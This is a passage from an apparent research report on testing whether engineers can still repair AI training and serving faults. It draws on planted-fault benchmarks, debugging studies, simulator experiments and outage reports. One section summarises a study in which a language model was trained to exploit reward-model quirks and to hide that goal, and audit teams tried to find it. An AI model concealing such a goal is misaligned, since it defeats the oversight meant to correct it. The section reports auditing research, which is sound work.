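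Testers should also leave out faults that the company's automatic tests normally catch. Real bugs reach a training run or a live service only if they get past those tests, so a planted bug that would have failed them is probably easier than the bugs engineers meet in practice. For the same reason, some faults should appear only at scale, because Wan and colleagues found that new code can pass small tests and still fail in a real training job. A small exercise can't include those faults. Planting one fault at a time doesn't reproduce the confusion of August 2025, when three faults were active at once.

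Scoring also needs care, because a fault may have several good repairs, and accepting only one can count a good repair as a failure. Kim and colleagues searched for alternatives to the official fix for each faulty model and found some that worked as well or better. When they compared debugging tools only with the official fixes, the best average recall (the share of the listed faults that a tool identified) was 0.31. When they also accepted the alternatives, the best score rose to 0.61.

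An engineer might fix a learning rate that is too high by lowering it or by choosing a different optimizer. If the tester accepts only the original line of code, the score will be too low because other valid repairs will count as failures. If any change that restores the model's accuracy is accepted, someone could pass by adjusting settings until accuracy improves. The tester could ask engineers to explain the cause before they change anything, and score the explanation separately.

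Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an old model by 2026 standards, and its average recall was 0.91. AI models can therefore already find most of the faults on a list like this, provided the program is small. Engineers who use AI every day have little reason to find such faults themselves, so an unassisted test might well show that they have lost some of this skill. But success on these small problems would not show that people could trace a fault across thousands of GPUs, so a balanced test needs faults from all four classes.

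| Class of fault | Example to plant | Symptom | Correct repair | Smallest system | What it would test in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash that software recovers from | Kill a machine, with automatic restart off and the newest checkpoint unreadable | The job stops | Restart from the last complete checkpoint | Two processes on one machine | Whether they can do the recovery software's work by hand; almost nothing if the software is on |
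| Crash that needs judgment | A routine that fails on texts longer than 4,096 tokens | The job crashes repeatedly at the same point in the data | Make the routine handle long texts | One GPU | Whether they can separate causes that produce the same error |
| Silent training fault | Remove gradient averaging for one layer | The loss falls normally while copies of the model diverge | Restore averaging and return to a checkpoint from before the divergence | Two processes on one machine; some design faults need a large model | Whether they know what healthy training looks like and can tell how far the damage has spread |
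| Silent loss of quality in serving | Drop the most probable token in one reply out of a hundred | Occasional strange answers, with normal speed and no errors | Restore the sampling rule and check it over many samples | One machine with a small model; two servers for a routing fault | Whether they can detect a small change in noisy results and connect it to a cause |

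## How well do people repair deliberately broken models and training code?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which engineers repair a large training or serving stack without AI help. The closest experiments use small models or short programs, and most involve very few people. In the experiment most like a repair test, the best participant undid almost all the damage to a broken language model but probably didn't fully reverse the fault. In another, 15 experts searched a program by hand and found, on average, less than one planted fault each.

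### A language model with shuffled tokens

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin et al., 2024) describes seven tasks that the research organisation METR built to compare AI agents with human experts at AI research. Participants have eight hours for each task. In Fix Embedding, they receive a damaged copy of GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, and try to restore its ability to predict text.

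The fault is in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the model's vocabulary. The model looks up a token's row when it reads that token, and uses the same table at the end to score every possible next token. METR shuffled the rows and left everything else intact. Suppose "the" gets the row that belongs to "seven", "cat" gets the row of "the", and "seven" gets the row of "cat". The model then reads "the cat" as if it were "seven the", and when its calculations point to "cat", it prints "seven".

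According to *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), solvers are told that only the embedding matrix changed, but not how. They get some training text and a smaller, undamaged model, but may not download any other weights or data. This stops them from restoring an undamaged checkpoint, as an engineer would at work.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) give the scoring rule in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. If L is the model's loss on text kept back for testing, the score is log(L − 1.5), and lower is better. Pan and colleagues put the loss at about 2.55 for the intact model and 10.5 for the broken one. The natural logarithm of 10.5 − 1.5 is 2.20, which matches the starting score that Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) report in *The Last Human-Written Paper*. A score s therefore converts back to a loss of 1.5 + eˢ:

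| Model | Score | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.05 | 2.55 | 1 in 13 |
| Best human repair | 0.16 | 2.67 | 1 in 14 |
| METR's own solution | 0.26 | 2.80 | 1 in 16 |
| Broken | 2.20 | 10.5 | 1 in 36,000 |

The broken model is barely better than one that gives every token the same probability, which would have a loss of 10.8. The best human removed about 98% of the loss added by the damage. Because the score is logarithmic, a small reduction in loss late in the repair can improve it as much as a large one early on. Halving L − 1.5 always improves the score by 0.69, whether the loss falls from 10.5 to 6 or from 3.5 to 2.5.

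One excellent result is weak evidence of how a typical expert would do. Across all seven tasks, Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The experts improved on the starting point in 82% of attempts and matched or beat METR's own solution in 24%. These percentages pool very different tasks, with only about ten attempts at each, and only one task starts from a planted fault.

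The experts could also use AI tools, which may have raised their scores, Kwa and colleagues warn. The results therefore can't count as unassisted repairs, although AI tools in 2024 were much weaker than those of 2026.

### Retraining instead of finding the shuffle

A participant could score well on Fix Embedding without discovering that the rows had been shuffled. METR's own solution trains the model in three phases instead of putting the rows back in order. It uses adapters, which are small trainable components added to a model, and lowers the learning rate from 10⁻³ in the first phase to 8 × 10⁻⁵ in the last.

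Liu and colleagues gave this solution to two agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked them to beat it. Early on, one agent tried to work out the original row order. Its reconstruction used only 43 different rows for 50,257 tokens, whereas a real reordering would use every row exactly once. The agent gave up and went back to training, which brought its score to 0.250 after three hours. Nearly six hours into the run, it tried to recover the order again, apparently having forgotten the first failure. The other agent had a record of approaches that had failed in earlier runs. It never tried to reverse the shuffle and reached 0.246 in about the same time.

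Putting every row back would restore the original model and give a score of about 0.05. The best human scored 0.16, so that person probably didn't do this either. Fix Embedding mostly measures how well people can retrain a damaged component, which is a different skill from diagnosis, though a valuable one for anyone who might have to rebuild a model.

An agent in Pan and colleagues' records improved the model after misdiagnosing it. It noticed that the rows of the damaged matrix had about half the vector length of those in the small undamaged model, and inferred that they were probably not just shuffled and might have been scaled down. The inference was poor because there is no particular reason for two separately trained models to have rows of the same length. The agent then retrained the matrix for 200 steps, and the loss fell to 7.38. In a comparable attempt, an agent instead tried many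 ways of rescaling the matrix and got the loss no lower than 10.15. Someone who saw only the falling loss in the first attempt would not know that the agent's diagnosis was wrong.

It is hard to say how well current AI agents would do on this task unaided. The Sonnet 4.6 agents beat METR's solution, but they started with a copy of it. One of them also had the records of 19 earlier runs by AI agents, none of which had arrived at METR's method. We can't tell from those records whether any earlier agent had beaten METR's score, because Liu and colleagues removed every attempt that did. The best human result is still clearly ahead of the first scores the Sonnet agents reached after three hours, although newer models may well have passed it.

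Pan and colleagues tested newer models on a narrower skill. They took past attempts at software and research tasks, cut each one off at a point where two directions were possible, and asked models which was better. One question was whether to retrain or rescale the shuffled matrix. Claude Opus 5 did best on the research questions, with 64%. A model had to choose correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. Even strong models often fail to recognise the more promising repair in advance. Fix Embedding does not measure how often human experts would recognise it, because METR scored only the final model.

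### Bugs planted in machine-learning programs

Experiments on debugging tools provide more evidence about whether people can find faults than about whether they can repair them. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) reports an experiment with 15 experts in deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a neural network learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The researchers put several faults into one program. In individual one-hour sessions, the experts looked for the faults with and without RLExplorer, a program that monitors training and warns of suspicious behaviour.

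The experts correctly diagnosed an average of 0.87 faults by hand and 3.13 with the tool. None of them found every fault by hand. Familiarity may explain part of the difference, since the experts seem to have worked on the same faulty program in both cases.

RLExplorer checks signs that an engineer could check by hand. For example, a learning program should try many actions at first and settle on the successful ones later. If it stops exploring too soon, it may settle on a poor strategy without crashing. RLExplorer tracks how quickly exploration declines and warns if the rate is too high. It correctly diagnosed ten of 12 real faults that programmers had described on Stack Overflow. In one of the two it missed, the program calculated its rewards wrongly. RLExplorer had no rule for that mistake, but it warned that the reward was staying far below the maximum.

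These results fit the evidence on silent faults in large training runs, where ordinary monitoring revealed little. The experts presumably knew what exploration was, but most failed to find the problem in a short session until a program measured the right quantity for them.

An earlier study found the same kind of benefit. Schoop, Huang and Hartmann (2021) built *UMLAUT*, a tool that examines a neural-network program and its behaviour during training, then shows error messages linked to the relevant code and to advice. When 15 participants debugged programs with planted bugs, they found and fixed significantly more bugs with the tool than in the baseline condition.

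That improvement is striking because UMLAUT is not especially good at finding faults by itself. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) cites tests on two collections of faulty models, where UMLAUT identified 49% of the models in one and 35% in the other, while a competing tool identified 87% and 68%. UMLAUT could still have helped people a lot if they find even fewer faults alone. The planted bugs may also have been the kinds UMLAUT was designed to catch. In that case, the experiment would show that people benefit from good warnings, but not how they cope with a fault that triggers no warning.

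With only 15 people, any estimate of ability is rough. If 12 of 15 engineers repaired a fault, the true success rate among similar engineers could plausibly be from about 52% to 96%. The participants also varied in experience, but there were too few of them to show whether experienced engineers do better.

The largest sample comes from teaching. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), 917 students solved programming exercises with an AI model whose code sometimes contained injected bugs. They succeeded in about 90% of 2,636 sessions. The injected bugs were mostly small, local changes that looked like plausible mistakes, and students could also encounter the model's own bugs.

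The comparison between the students and the reinforcement-learning experts shows how much a score depends on the choice of faults. A student working on a short exercise with arrays can usually run the code and see a wrong answer at once, while the experts had to work out whether a slowly improving program was improving as it should. Because of this difference, and because the students worked with the AI model, their higher scores don't show that they are better at repair than the experts. A company could get a pass rate near 90% or near zero from similar engineers by changing which faults it plants.

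### A search for a planted goal

The fault can also be in the goal a model has learned. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which one team trained a model to have a hidden goal and other teams tried to discover it.

The goal concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The first team taught the language model that reward models have certain quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. These quirks were fictional. The team then trained the language model to exploit some of them and to hide this. The model also began to exploit some quirks that it had only read about. It had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models, whatever the user wanted.

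Four teams had three days to investigate the model, knowing that something might be wrong with it but not what. Three teams had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, writing prompts intended to expose strange behaviour, and using interpretability tools, which look for recognisable concepts in a model's internal calculations.

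Access plausibly matters, because a few documents about the quirks could reveal the goal. But one failure among four teams is weak statistical evidence. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the team with less access still had a one-in-four chance of being that team. The teams also differed in their members and methods.

The teams only had to find the goal, not remove it, so the exercise tested detection and diagnosis. It was also easier than real life in one respect, because investigators who expect a planted problem will keep searching after an ordinary engineer would have stopped. Still, it is the best evidence here that people can discover an unusual fault in a model without being told where to look. It also suggests that the organisers of a repair test should give engineers the access they would have at work, since a test with less access may measure the effect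 of that restriction instead of the engineers' ability.

### Cloud faults and the missing human scores

Benchmarks for AI agents now contain many planted faults in cloud services. *SREGym* (2026) has 90 problems. For each, it runs applications and their supporting systems in a realistic environment and breaks something. The agent submits a written diagnosis and then tries to mitigate the problem. Some problems also include brief, minor disturbances that the agent must distinguish from the real cause. These problems are less artificial than the military's tests, in which technicians knew there was only one fault.

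*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) is larger, with 754 cases of 57 types of fault. Its developers caused each fault in a running system, checked that it had taken effect, and saved what diagnostic tools would show. They then tested 11 AI models on this saved evidence, letting each model choose what to inspect. The models sometimes named the right component and type of fault without collecting all the evidence needed to support the answer.

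Neither benchmark appears to include scores for human engineers, so the results can be used to compare AI models but don't show whether an experienced engineer would do better. A company could test this with its own staff. *SREGym* would be better for testing a complete repair, because participants can change a live system and see what happens. *Cloud-OpsBench* would be easier to repeat and would give everyone identical evidence, but participants could only diagnose the saved incidents.

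The company would have to choose carefully which people to test. When METR gave outside contractors five real issues from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. These were ordinary software tasks, not planted faults, but the gap in speed would matter in a repair test too. One task, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93. The contractors were skilled professionals, but they often did not know the tools METR used. One of their questions was "what is DVC?", referring to a program for tracking versions of data.

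The contractors were also less reliable judges of finished work. When METR asked people to score proposed solutions, Kwa and colleagues found correlations of 88% to 91% for maintainers' scores and only 50% to 60% for contractors' scores. People who don't know a system may therefore have trouble both changing it and recognising a good change. Five issues are too few to estimate the size of the difference, but it is larger than most effects in the studies of debugging.

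Unfamiliarity with the code could be a serious problem for companies where AI writes most of it. Maintainers usually know a system well because they have spent years writing and fixing it. Engineers who have only reviewed an AI's changes may know the system better than a contractor would, but perhaps not as well as those maintainers. A benchmark built on unfamiliar applications could not detect this loss of knowledge, because every participant would be new to the code. To detect it, a company would have to test its engineers on its own systems.

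Pay also affects human scores. METR offered its contractors bonuses for success and speed, and many failed tasks because they guessed or gave up to move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. METR would pay them for up to eight hours on a task, but by the method used for AI models, they succeeded half the time on tasks about an hour and a half long. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low. An engineer repairing an outage at work usually can't skip it for an easier task.

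### After people have worked with AI

None of these studies shows whether people become worse at repair after relying on AI. The best experiment on a related question is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, by Shen and Tamkin (2026) at Anthropic. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They randomly assigned the engineers to complete tasks in Trio with or without an AI assistant, then gave everyone a quiz to take without AI.

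The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, against 67% for those who had not. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find or explain errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

The engineers without AI ran into more errors while they worked and had to resolve them alone. This probably helped them on the quiz, and it supports Bainbridge's view that people learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. If an engineer forgets to wait for a task to finish, gets a confusing error and works out the cause, they are more likely to recognise that mistake later.

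Scores also seemed to depend on how people used AI. People who handed over the coding, or repeatedly asked AI to fix their errors, tended to score below 40%, while those who asked for explanations or checked their understanding of the generated code tended to score 65% or more. But each style had only a handful of users, and people chose their own style, so the more curious engineers may have asked better questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway.

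This experiment is good evidence that AI can stop people from learning to debug something new, but it doesn't show that they lose skills they already have. It is therefore most relevant to recent recruits and engineers who take over unfamiliar code, and less relevant to someone who spent ten years debugging training runs before AI could help. The experiment was also short, and it tested debugging with quiz questions, while repairing a running system takes other skills, such as deciding what to measure.

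In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with AI is also harder for anyone to change. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. Some developers added a feature to a Java web application with AI assistants, and others did so without them. Different developers then extended the resulting code without AI. They extended the code written with AI slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance.

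These results are reassuring about the code itself, and they come from a much larger sample than the debugging studies. But the developers in the first phase had supervised every change to a fairly small application. An AI company has far more code, and its engineers may have examined some of it only briefly. Extending a working program is also easier in one respect than repairing a broken one, because the developer can start by assuming the existing parts work. Borg and colleagues recommended research on two risks their experiment did not measure. AI might produce too much code, and developers might understand less of what they build because they put less thought into it.

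The two experiments suggest that what engineers fail to learn is a greater danger than any peculiarity of AI-written code. This conclusion is tentative because one experiment involved only 52 people learning a library, and the other involved 151 people working on a single application.

To find out whether existing repair skills decline, researchers would need to test engineers without AI before and after a long period of relying on it, or compare heavy users with similar engineers who had used it little. They could borrow some methods from *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), in which volunteers tried to fix faulty programs, one group with AI and the other without. Its researchers recorded the volunteers' screens during sessions of about two hours and did not tell them the study's purpose beforehand. A recording would show whether an engineer tested a sensible explanation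 or just tried changes until something worked.

The comparison may soon become difficult. At a company where Claude writes 90% of contributions, few engineers may still work without it, and those who do may differ from their colleagues in other ways. A company that wants to measure a decline would do better to record its engineers' unassisted performance now and test the same people again later.

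## Do results from drills carry over to real failures?

A company that tests its engineers before and after years of relying on AI could learn whether they have become worse at drills. To conclude that they have also become worse at real repairs, it would have to assume that performance in drills reflects performance in real repairs. In the military's records, technicians took far longer on real failures than on planted ones, which casts some doubt on this assumption, but the faults and the working conditions also differed. Simulators allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can give the same people the same failure in two forms.

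### Pilots who knew what was coming

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes an experiment published in 2013 by Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. The pilots first faced emergencies as presented in their training, and all 18 responded correctly to every one. They then faced the same emergencies in unfamiliar circumstances, and frequently struggled or made critical errors.

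*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* lists the three emergencies: an engine failure on take-off, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) close to the ground, and an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Surprised pilots took longer to respond and carried out the procedures less correctly.

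The pilots knew the procedures, since they had performed them without a mistake in the familiar version, but they lacked practice in recognising when to use them. Casner blamed drills in which people know "exactly what's coming and when", and Geven said that recognition is a skill people have to learn. A pilot who expects a stall can begin the recovery at the first sign of one, while a pilot who doesn't expect it has to work out which of several explanations fits the signs, and under stress may settle on a wrong one.

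Announcing a drill in a serving stack would make it easier in the same way. If the organisers say that a sampling fault will appear at ten o'clock, the engineer doesn't have to notice that the answers have got worse, or work out whether the router or the model is to blame. The engineer mostly has to correct the fault, which may be the easiest step.

The size of the effect may not carry over to engineers. Pilots near the ground have seconds to act, while engineers can often roll back and think. The pilots may have been startled as well as surprised. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, a 2026 simulator study, separated the two by using sudden, loud or immediately threatening events to startle pilots, and rare, unfamiliar or puzzling ones to surprise them. A wrong temperature setting makes no noise, so engineers probably suffer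 more from surprise than startle.

Drill results also depend on how recently people reviewed the procedure. In other simulator research, pilots who had not had a refresher on stall recovery had trouble recovering from a stall. So a company that briefs its engineers on restoring checkpoints in the morning and tests them that afternoon would learn little about how they would do in an ordinary week.

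### A leak behind another fault

Even a surprise drill can be too easy if the symptoms make the cause obvious. An experiment with nuclear operators shows how to make the symptoms less helpful without changing the fault people have to find.

In a pressurized water reactor, hot radioactive water flows through thin tubes in a steam generator and boils the clean water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the clean water, and the crew must find the leaking generator and isolate it. Fourteen crews of licensed operators faced two versions of this accident in 2006 in the Halden Reactor Project's simulator in Norway. *International HRA Empirical Study*, by Bye, Lois and colleagues, reports on these trials. HRA stands for human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to fail at a task.

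In the simple version, a tube broke and the operators had their usual instruments. In the complex one, a steam pipe broke at the same time as the tube, and the reactor shut down automatically. Valves on the main steam lines then closed, as the operators would expect. The radiation readings on the steam side also failed, which the operators could not immediately tell. They therefore faced a real fault that explained the shutdown, and had lost the most direct sign of the broken tube.

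A crew that passes the plain version has shown that it can follow a clear signal to the leak, but not that it would keep looking after finding a broken steam pipe. Because the same crews faced both versions, differences in ability between crews can't explain a difference in results between the versions. However, a broken steam pipe also gives the operators more to do, which could slow them down even if it didn't mislead them.

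The organisers designed the experiment to check predictions, not to grade the crews. Thirteen teams of analysts used HRA methods to predict how the crews would do on particular actions, and the researchers compared the predictions with what happened. Earlier attempts to measure reliability by counting failures in simulators had struggled because trained crews rarely fail. If a crew has a 1% chance of failing at an action, the chance of at least one failure among 14 crews is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%. Fourteen successes would therefore do little to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a thousand. Timing the crews and adding a harder version both give researchers more to compare.

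A tester could build a similar pair of faults for a serving stack. In the plain version, one machine drops the most probable token from some of its answers, and the quality monitor shows the decline. In the complex version, the same fault occurs, but another machine crashes at the same moment and the monitor is stuck on its last normal score. To find the first fault, engineers would have to doubt the monitor and keep looking after replacing the crashed machine.

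The two experiments point to separate weaknesses in drills. People who have been told about a drill don't have to notice that something is wrong, and a single fault with clear symptoms doesn't test whether they can see past misleading ones. Making the drill a surprise fixes only the first weakness. Amazon kept the exact time of its GameDay power cuts secret, but an engineer whose servers have all stopped at once has a good idea of where to look.

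Testers can't make drills cover every real failure simply by adding more faults to their list. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that advanced aircraft can get into too many different states for checklists to cover them all. They also expect the remaining surprises to become rarer and more unusual as automation improves. They want pilots to develop flexible problem-solving as well as set responses, but acknowledge a gap in measuring that skill during unexpected events, so AI companies can't just borrow a score for it from aviation.

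### Facebook's outage of October 2021

Facebook, now called Meta, had run large drills for years before a real outage tested them on 4 October 2021. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a talk by a Meta engineer (Richard, 2022). The company's own account, published the next day, shows which parts of the recovery the drills had covered (Facebook, 2021).

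During routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that links Facebook's data centres. The command instead took down every connection in the backbone. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

The failure then spread to Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses. These servers stop advertising their location to the internet if they cannot reach the data centres, which is sensible when one site has a bad connection. But the whole backbone was down, so the servers at every site stopped advertising. They were still running, but users' computers could not reach them to look up Facebook's address.

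Engineers could not reach the data centres over the network because both the normal connection and the separate emergency one were down. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but security slowed them down because the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. The engineers could confirm the problem and restore the backbone only after they got in.

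They then had to restart the services without causing another crash. Power use had fallen by tens of megawatts in individual data centres, and restoring all the traffic at once could have overloaded anything from the electrical systems to the caches, which store frequently used data. Facebook had practised for this in its "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. The company credits these drills with giving engineers the experience and confidence to increase the load gradually, and the services returned without another systemwide failure.

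But Facebook had never run a storm drill that simulated the loss of the whole backbone. When a drill takes out one region, engineers can presumably still use the network and tools elsewhere, so the drills seem to have prepared them for the restart but not for getting access without those tools. It is encouraging that what they had learned carried over to a restart much larger than any they had practised, though it was still the same kind of task.

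This evidence comes from one outage, as described by a company with some interest in showing that its drills worked. Nobody can say how the restart would have gone without the drills. When Communications of the ACM asked about the auditing tool, Facebook said it had nothing to add to its post. The exact command and bug remain unknown, so outsiders cannot judge how difficult the diagnosis was.

Many employees also knew about the storms in advance. SiliconANGLE (2016) reports that signs on the walls announced upcoming drills, and that even the people restocking the kitchens at headquarters knew about them. Before one drill, the team forgot to tell other offices, and the traffic problems surprised staff there. Judging by the pilots' results, that drill was probably a better test of whether people notice a problem than the announced drills were.

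### Whether drills improve later repairs

No published trial seems to have compared how engineers who did drills and engineers who did none repaired real failures. Aviation has a closer test, a simulator experiment in which researchers gave some pilots more unpredictable and varied training than others. The groups performed about equally well in control tests, but the researchers concluded that the varied training transferred better to unexpected situations. That is a good reason to vary drills, but the experiment doesn't show how much better drills are than no drills, and its final test was still in a simulator.

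A company might instead compare its average repair time before and after it introduces drills. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, uses simulation to show why this comparison is unreliable. For each of three companies, Davidovič repeatedly drew two random samples of incidents with realistic durations, shortened every incident in one sample by 10%, and compared the mean repair times.

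Arnott's *What are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes results in which the mean repair time got worse in 38% of the runs for the first company, 40% for the second and 20% for the third, even though the improvement was real in every run. A company like the second could introduce drills that work and still have a 40% chance of seeing its mean repair time rise.

The cause is the long tail of slow repairs that also appeared in the military's field records. *Measuring Incident Duration*, an analysis that builds on Davidovič's work, approximates the second company's incident durations with a lognormal distribution in which half the incidents last less than 70 minutes and one in twenty lasts more than about nine hours. The mean is then about 153 minutes, and the longest 5% of incidents account for roughly 35% of all repair time. If a company has 100 incidents a year, two extra incidents from that top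 5% would raise the mean by about 19 minutes, which is more than the 15 minutes by which a 10% improvement would lower it.

The geometric mean is less sensitive to the tail. To calculate it, one averages the logarithms of the repair times and converts the result back into minutes. Repairs of 20, 40 and 180 minutes have an ordinary mean of 80 minutes but a geometric mean of about 52. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms and each group has n incidents, the difference between the two groups' average logarithms has a standard error of

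σ√(2/n)

In this example σ is 1.25, so with 100 incidents in each group the standard error is 0.177. A 10% reduction changes the average logarithm by only 0.105, which is easy to mistake for chance. A 50% reduction changes it by 0.693, nearly four standard errors. Simulations with the geometric mean gave these results:

| True reduction in repair time | Incidents in each group | How often the test detected it |
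|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years to collect 4,000 before the drills and 4,000 after them. But *Measuring Incident Duration* uses these figures to argue against entirely abandoning repair times as a measure. If drills halved repair times, two years of records would probably show it, and 80 companies that pooled their data could detect a 10% change in a year.

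Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that as a system becomes more reliable, its familiar failures disappear and the remaining ones are more complex and more often new. Responders have to improvise, so repair times depend on how well placed they happen to be to handle each failure. It concludes that mean time to repair will "forever be useless", because repair times never settle into a stable pattern that a company could compare from year to year.

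The pessimistic argument goes too far for failures that repeat often, such as broken hard drives, because the records are large enough to show a trend. A big training cluster also produces many similar failures, but software now recovers from most of them by itself, so the argument applies best to the failures that people still have to handle.

AI makes the average even harder to interpret. Suppose a team handles ten incidents a month, of which eight take 20 minutes and two take 200. The mean is 56 minutes. If an AI model takes over the eight easy ones, the mean for people rises to 200 minutes, although nobody has become slower. A manager could mistake this for a loss of skill, or for evidence that the team's drills had failed. De Vesine and Luck, two engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, warn that averages can also give people bad incentives. A team judged on its average has little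 reason to prevent the easy failures that keep that average low.

Drills have a statistical advantage because everyone can face the same faults. If using identical faults cut σ from 1.25 to 0.5, a comparison of 100 repairs in each group would detect a 25% change about 98% of the time, instead of 36%. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but identical faults would probably reduce σ, since much of the variation in real repair times comes from differences between failures. Drills could therefore show a modest change in skill that a company's incident records are too noisy to show, but only for the faults it planted rather than the real failures it cares about.

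### Defects that drills find anyway

Many people who run drills would say the main purpose is to find weaknesses, not to predict anyone's performance. SiliconANGLE reported that the ultimate result of Facebook's storm drills was "a better understanding of where things are going to break". Google's exercises likewise produced long lists of things to repair.

This is a strong defence, because a defect in a tool or procedure doesn't depend on how realistic the drill was. A conference line that can hold only 40 callers in an exercise will hold only 40 in an earthquake. If Facebook had switched off its internal DNS for an hour, even in a drill that everyone knew about, it would probably have discovered that its engineers' tools needed DNS to work. It could have fixed that dependency without knowing how skilled the participants were.

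Similarly, when people take an easy test, failing is stronger evidence than passing. Suppose half of a company's engineers could handle a certain real failure. In an announced drill with clean symptoms, 95% of those engineers pass, but so do 80% of the others. An engineer who passes then has a 54% chance of being able to handle the real failure (0.95/1.75), barely above the 50% before the drill. One who fails has a 20% chance (0.05/0.25). These rates are invented, but the pattern holds for any test that nearly everyone passes. An easy drill can identify some of the engineers who need help, but passing it is weak evidence that the rest could handle the real failure.

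The defence is less useful to a company that wants to know whether its engineers are losing skills, because fixing defects makes later drills easier, which can hide a decline.

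## Which kinds of understanding can a successful repair leave untested?

A drill tests only the knowledge that repairs require, even if it predicts real repairs perfectly, and many repairs require very little. In Fix Embedding, people could score well by retraining the broken model without discovering the shuffle. A company that wants to know whether its engineers understand an AI-built system therefore has to consider how much they could fix without understanding it.

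### How people find faults

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen spent much of his career studying how technicians and plant operators diagnose faults. *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis* (Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt, 1990) draws partly on observations in electronic maintenance workshops. Rasmussen's work distinguishes several diagnostic strategies that require different knowledge.

The quickest way to make a repair is to match the symptoms to a known fault, which works only if somebody has seen the fault before. An engineer who sees incoherent replies from one machine in ten may remember that a wrong temperature setting caused the same problem last year. The engineer can then correct the setting without knowing how temperature changes a token's probability.

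Another strategy is to follow a request through the system, from the router to the inference engine to the sampling code, and check the output at each stage. If a part receives normal input and produces abnormal output, the fault is in that part. The engineer needs a map of the system and some way to recognise normal output, but doesn't need to know how each part works internally.

Testing hypotheses takes more understanding. The engineer supposes a cause, works out what else would be true if that were the cause, and checks. In the temperature example, normal scores suggested that the fault was in the sampling code, because damaged parameters would have made the scores wrong too. To predict how each fault would affect the scores, an engineer has to know what each part does.

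Engineers also have shortcuts that need less knowledge than any of these strategies. Restarting a program clears whatever went wrong in its memory. Replacing a suspect machine works whether the fault was in a chip or a cable. Rolling back removes a bad change even if nobody has identified it. In ByteDance's largest training jobs, these three shortcuts resolved most failures.

Bisection is a quick way to find the change that broke a service. Suppose the service worked on Monday and fails on Friday, after 1,000 changes. An engineer tests the version after the first 500. If it works, the bad change is among the last 500; otherwise, it is among the first 500. Each test halves the number of changes left to search, so ten tests are enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The engineer doesn't have to read any code until the tests have identified the bad change.

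But bisection finds the change that made the fault appear, which may not be the one that contains the mistake. If change 200 introduces a routine that mishandles long texts, and change 700 starts sending it long texts, bisection identifies change 700. Undoing that change restores the service but leaves the faulty routine in place.

### How much theory helps

A successful repair can leave someone's knowledge of theory untested, because repair may not depend heavily on it. In *Review and evaluation of empirical research in troubleshooting* (1985), Morris and Rouse concluded that teaching people the theoretical principles behind a system is not an effective way to make them good troubleshooters. Guidance on how to use knowledge of the system during the search helped more. This makes sense, because a technician can know how every component in a radar works and still not know which of a hundred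 points to measure first.

Schaafstal, Schraagen and van Berlo, in *Cognitive task analysis and innovation of training* (2000), designed a better course for new technicians after watching people troubleshoot at work. Their method, Structured Troubleshooting, teaches a general search strategy and a description of the equipment's functions at several levels of detail. A technician first decides which major function has failed, then which smaller function within it, and so on down to a replaceable part.

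Technicians trained this way solved twice as many malfunctions as those with traditional training, and in less time. A related conference paper, *Structured Troubleshooting*, reports that the traditional course could also be shortened by a third without making technicians worse at troubleshooting. Much of what the traditional course taught therefore seems to have made no difference to repair. It may have mattered for other work, such as modifying the equipment, but a repair test would not show that.

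These results mean that people can know the theory without being able to repair the equipment, or the reverse, so a company can't infer one from the other. Repair may still require some understanding, since the successful course taught people what the parts of the equipment were for.

### PaLM's loss spikes

Engineers can fix a problem in training a large AI model before they understand its cause. In 2022 Google published PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Its loss spiked on about 20 occasions during training, according to *COPUS* (2026). Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the spike, skipped the data that had triggered it and resumed training.

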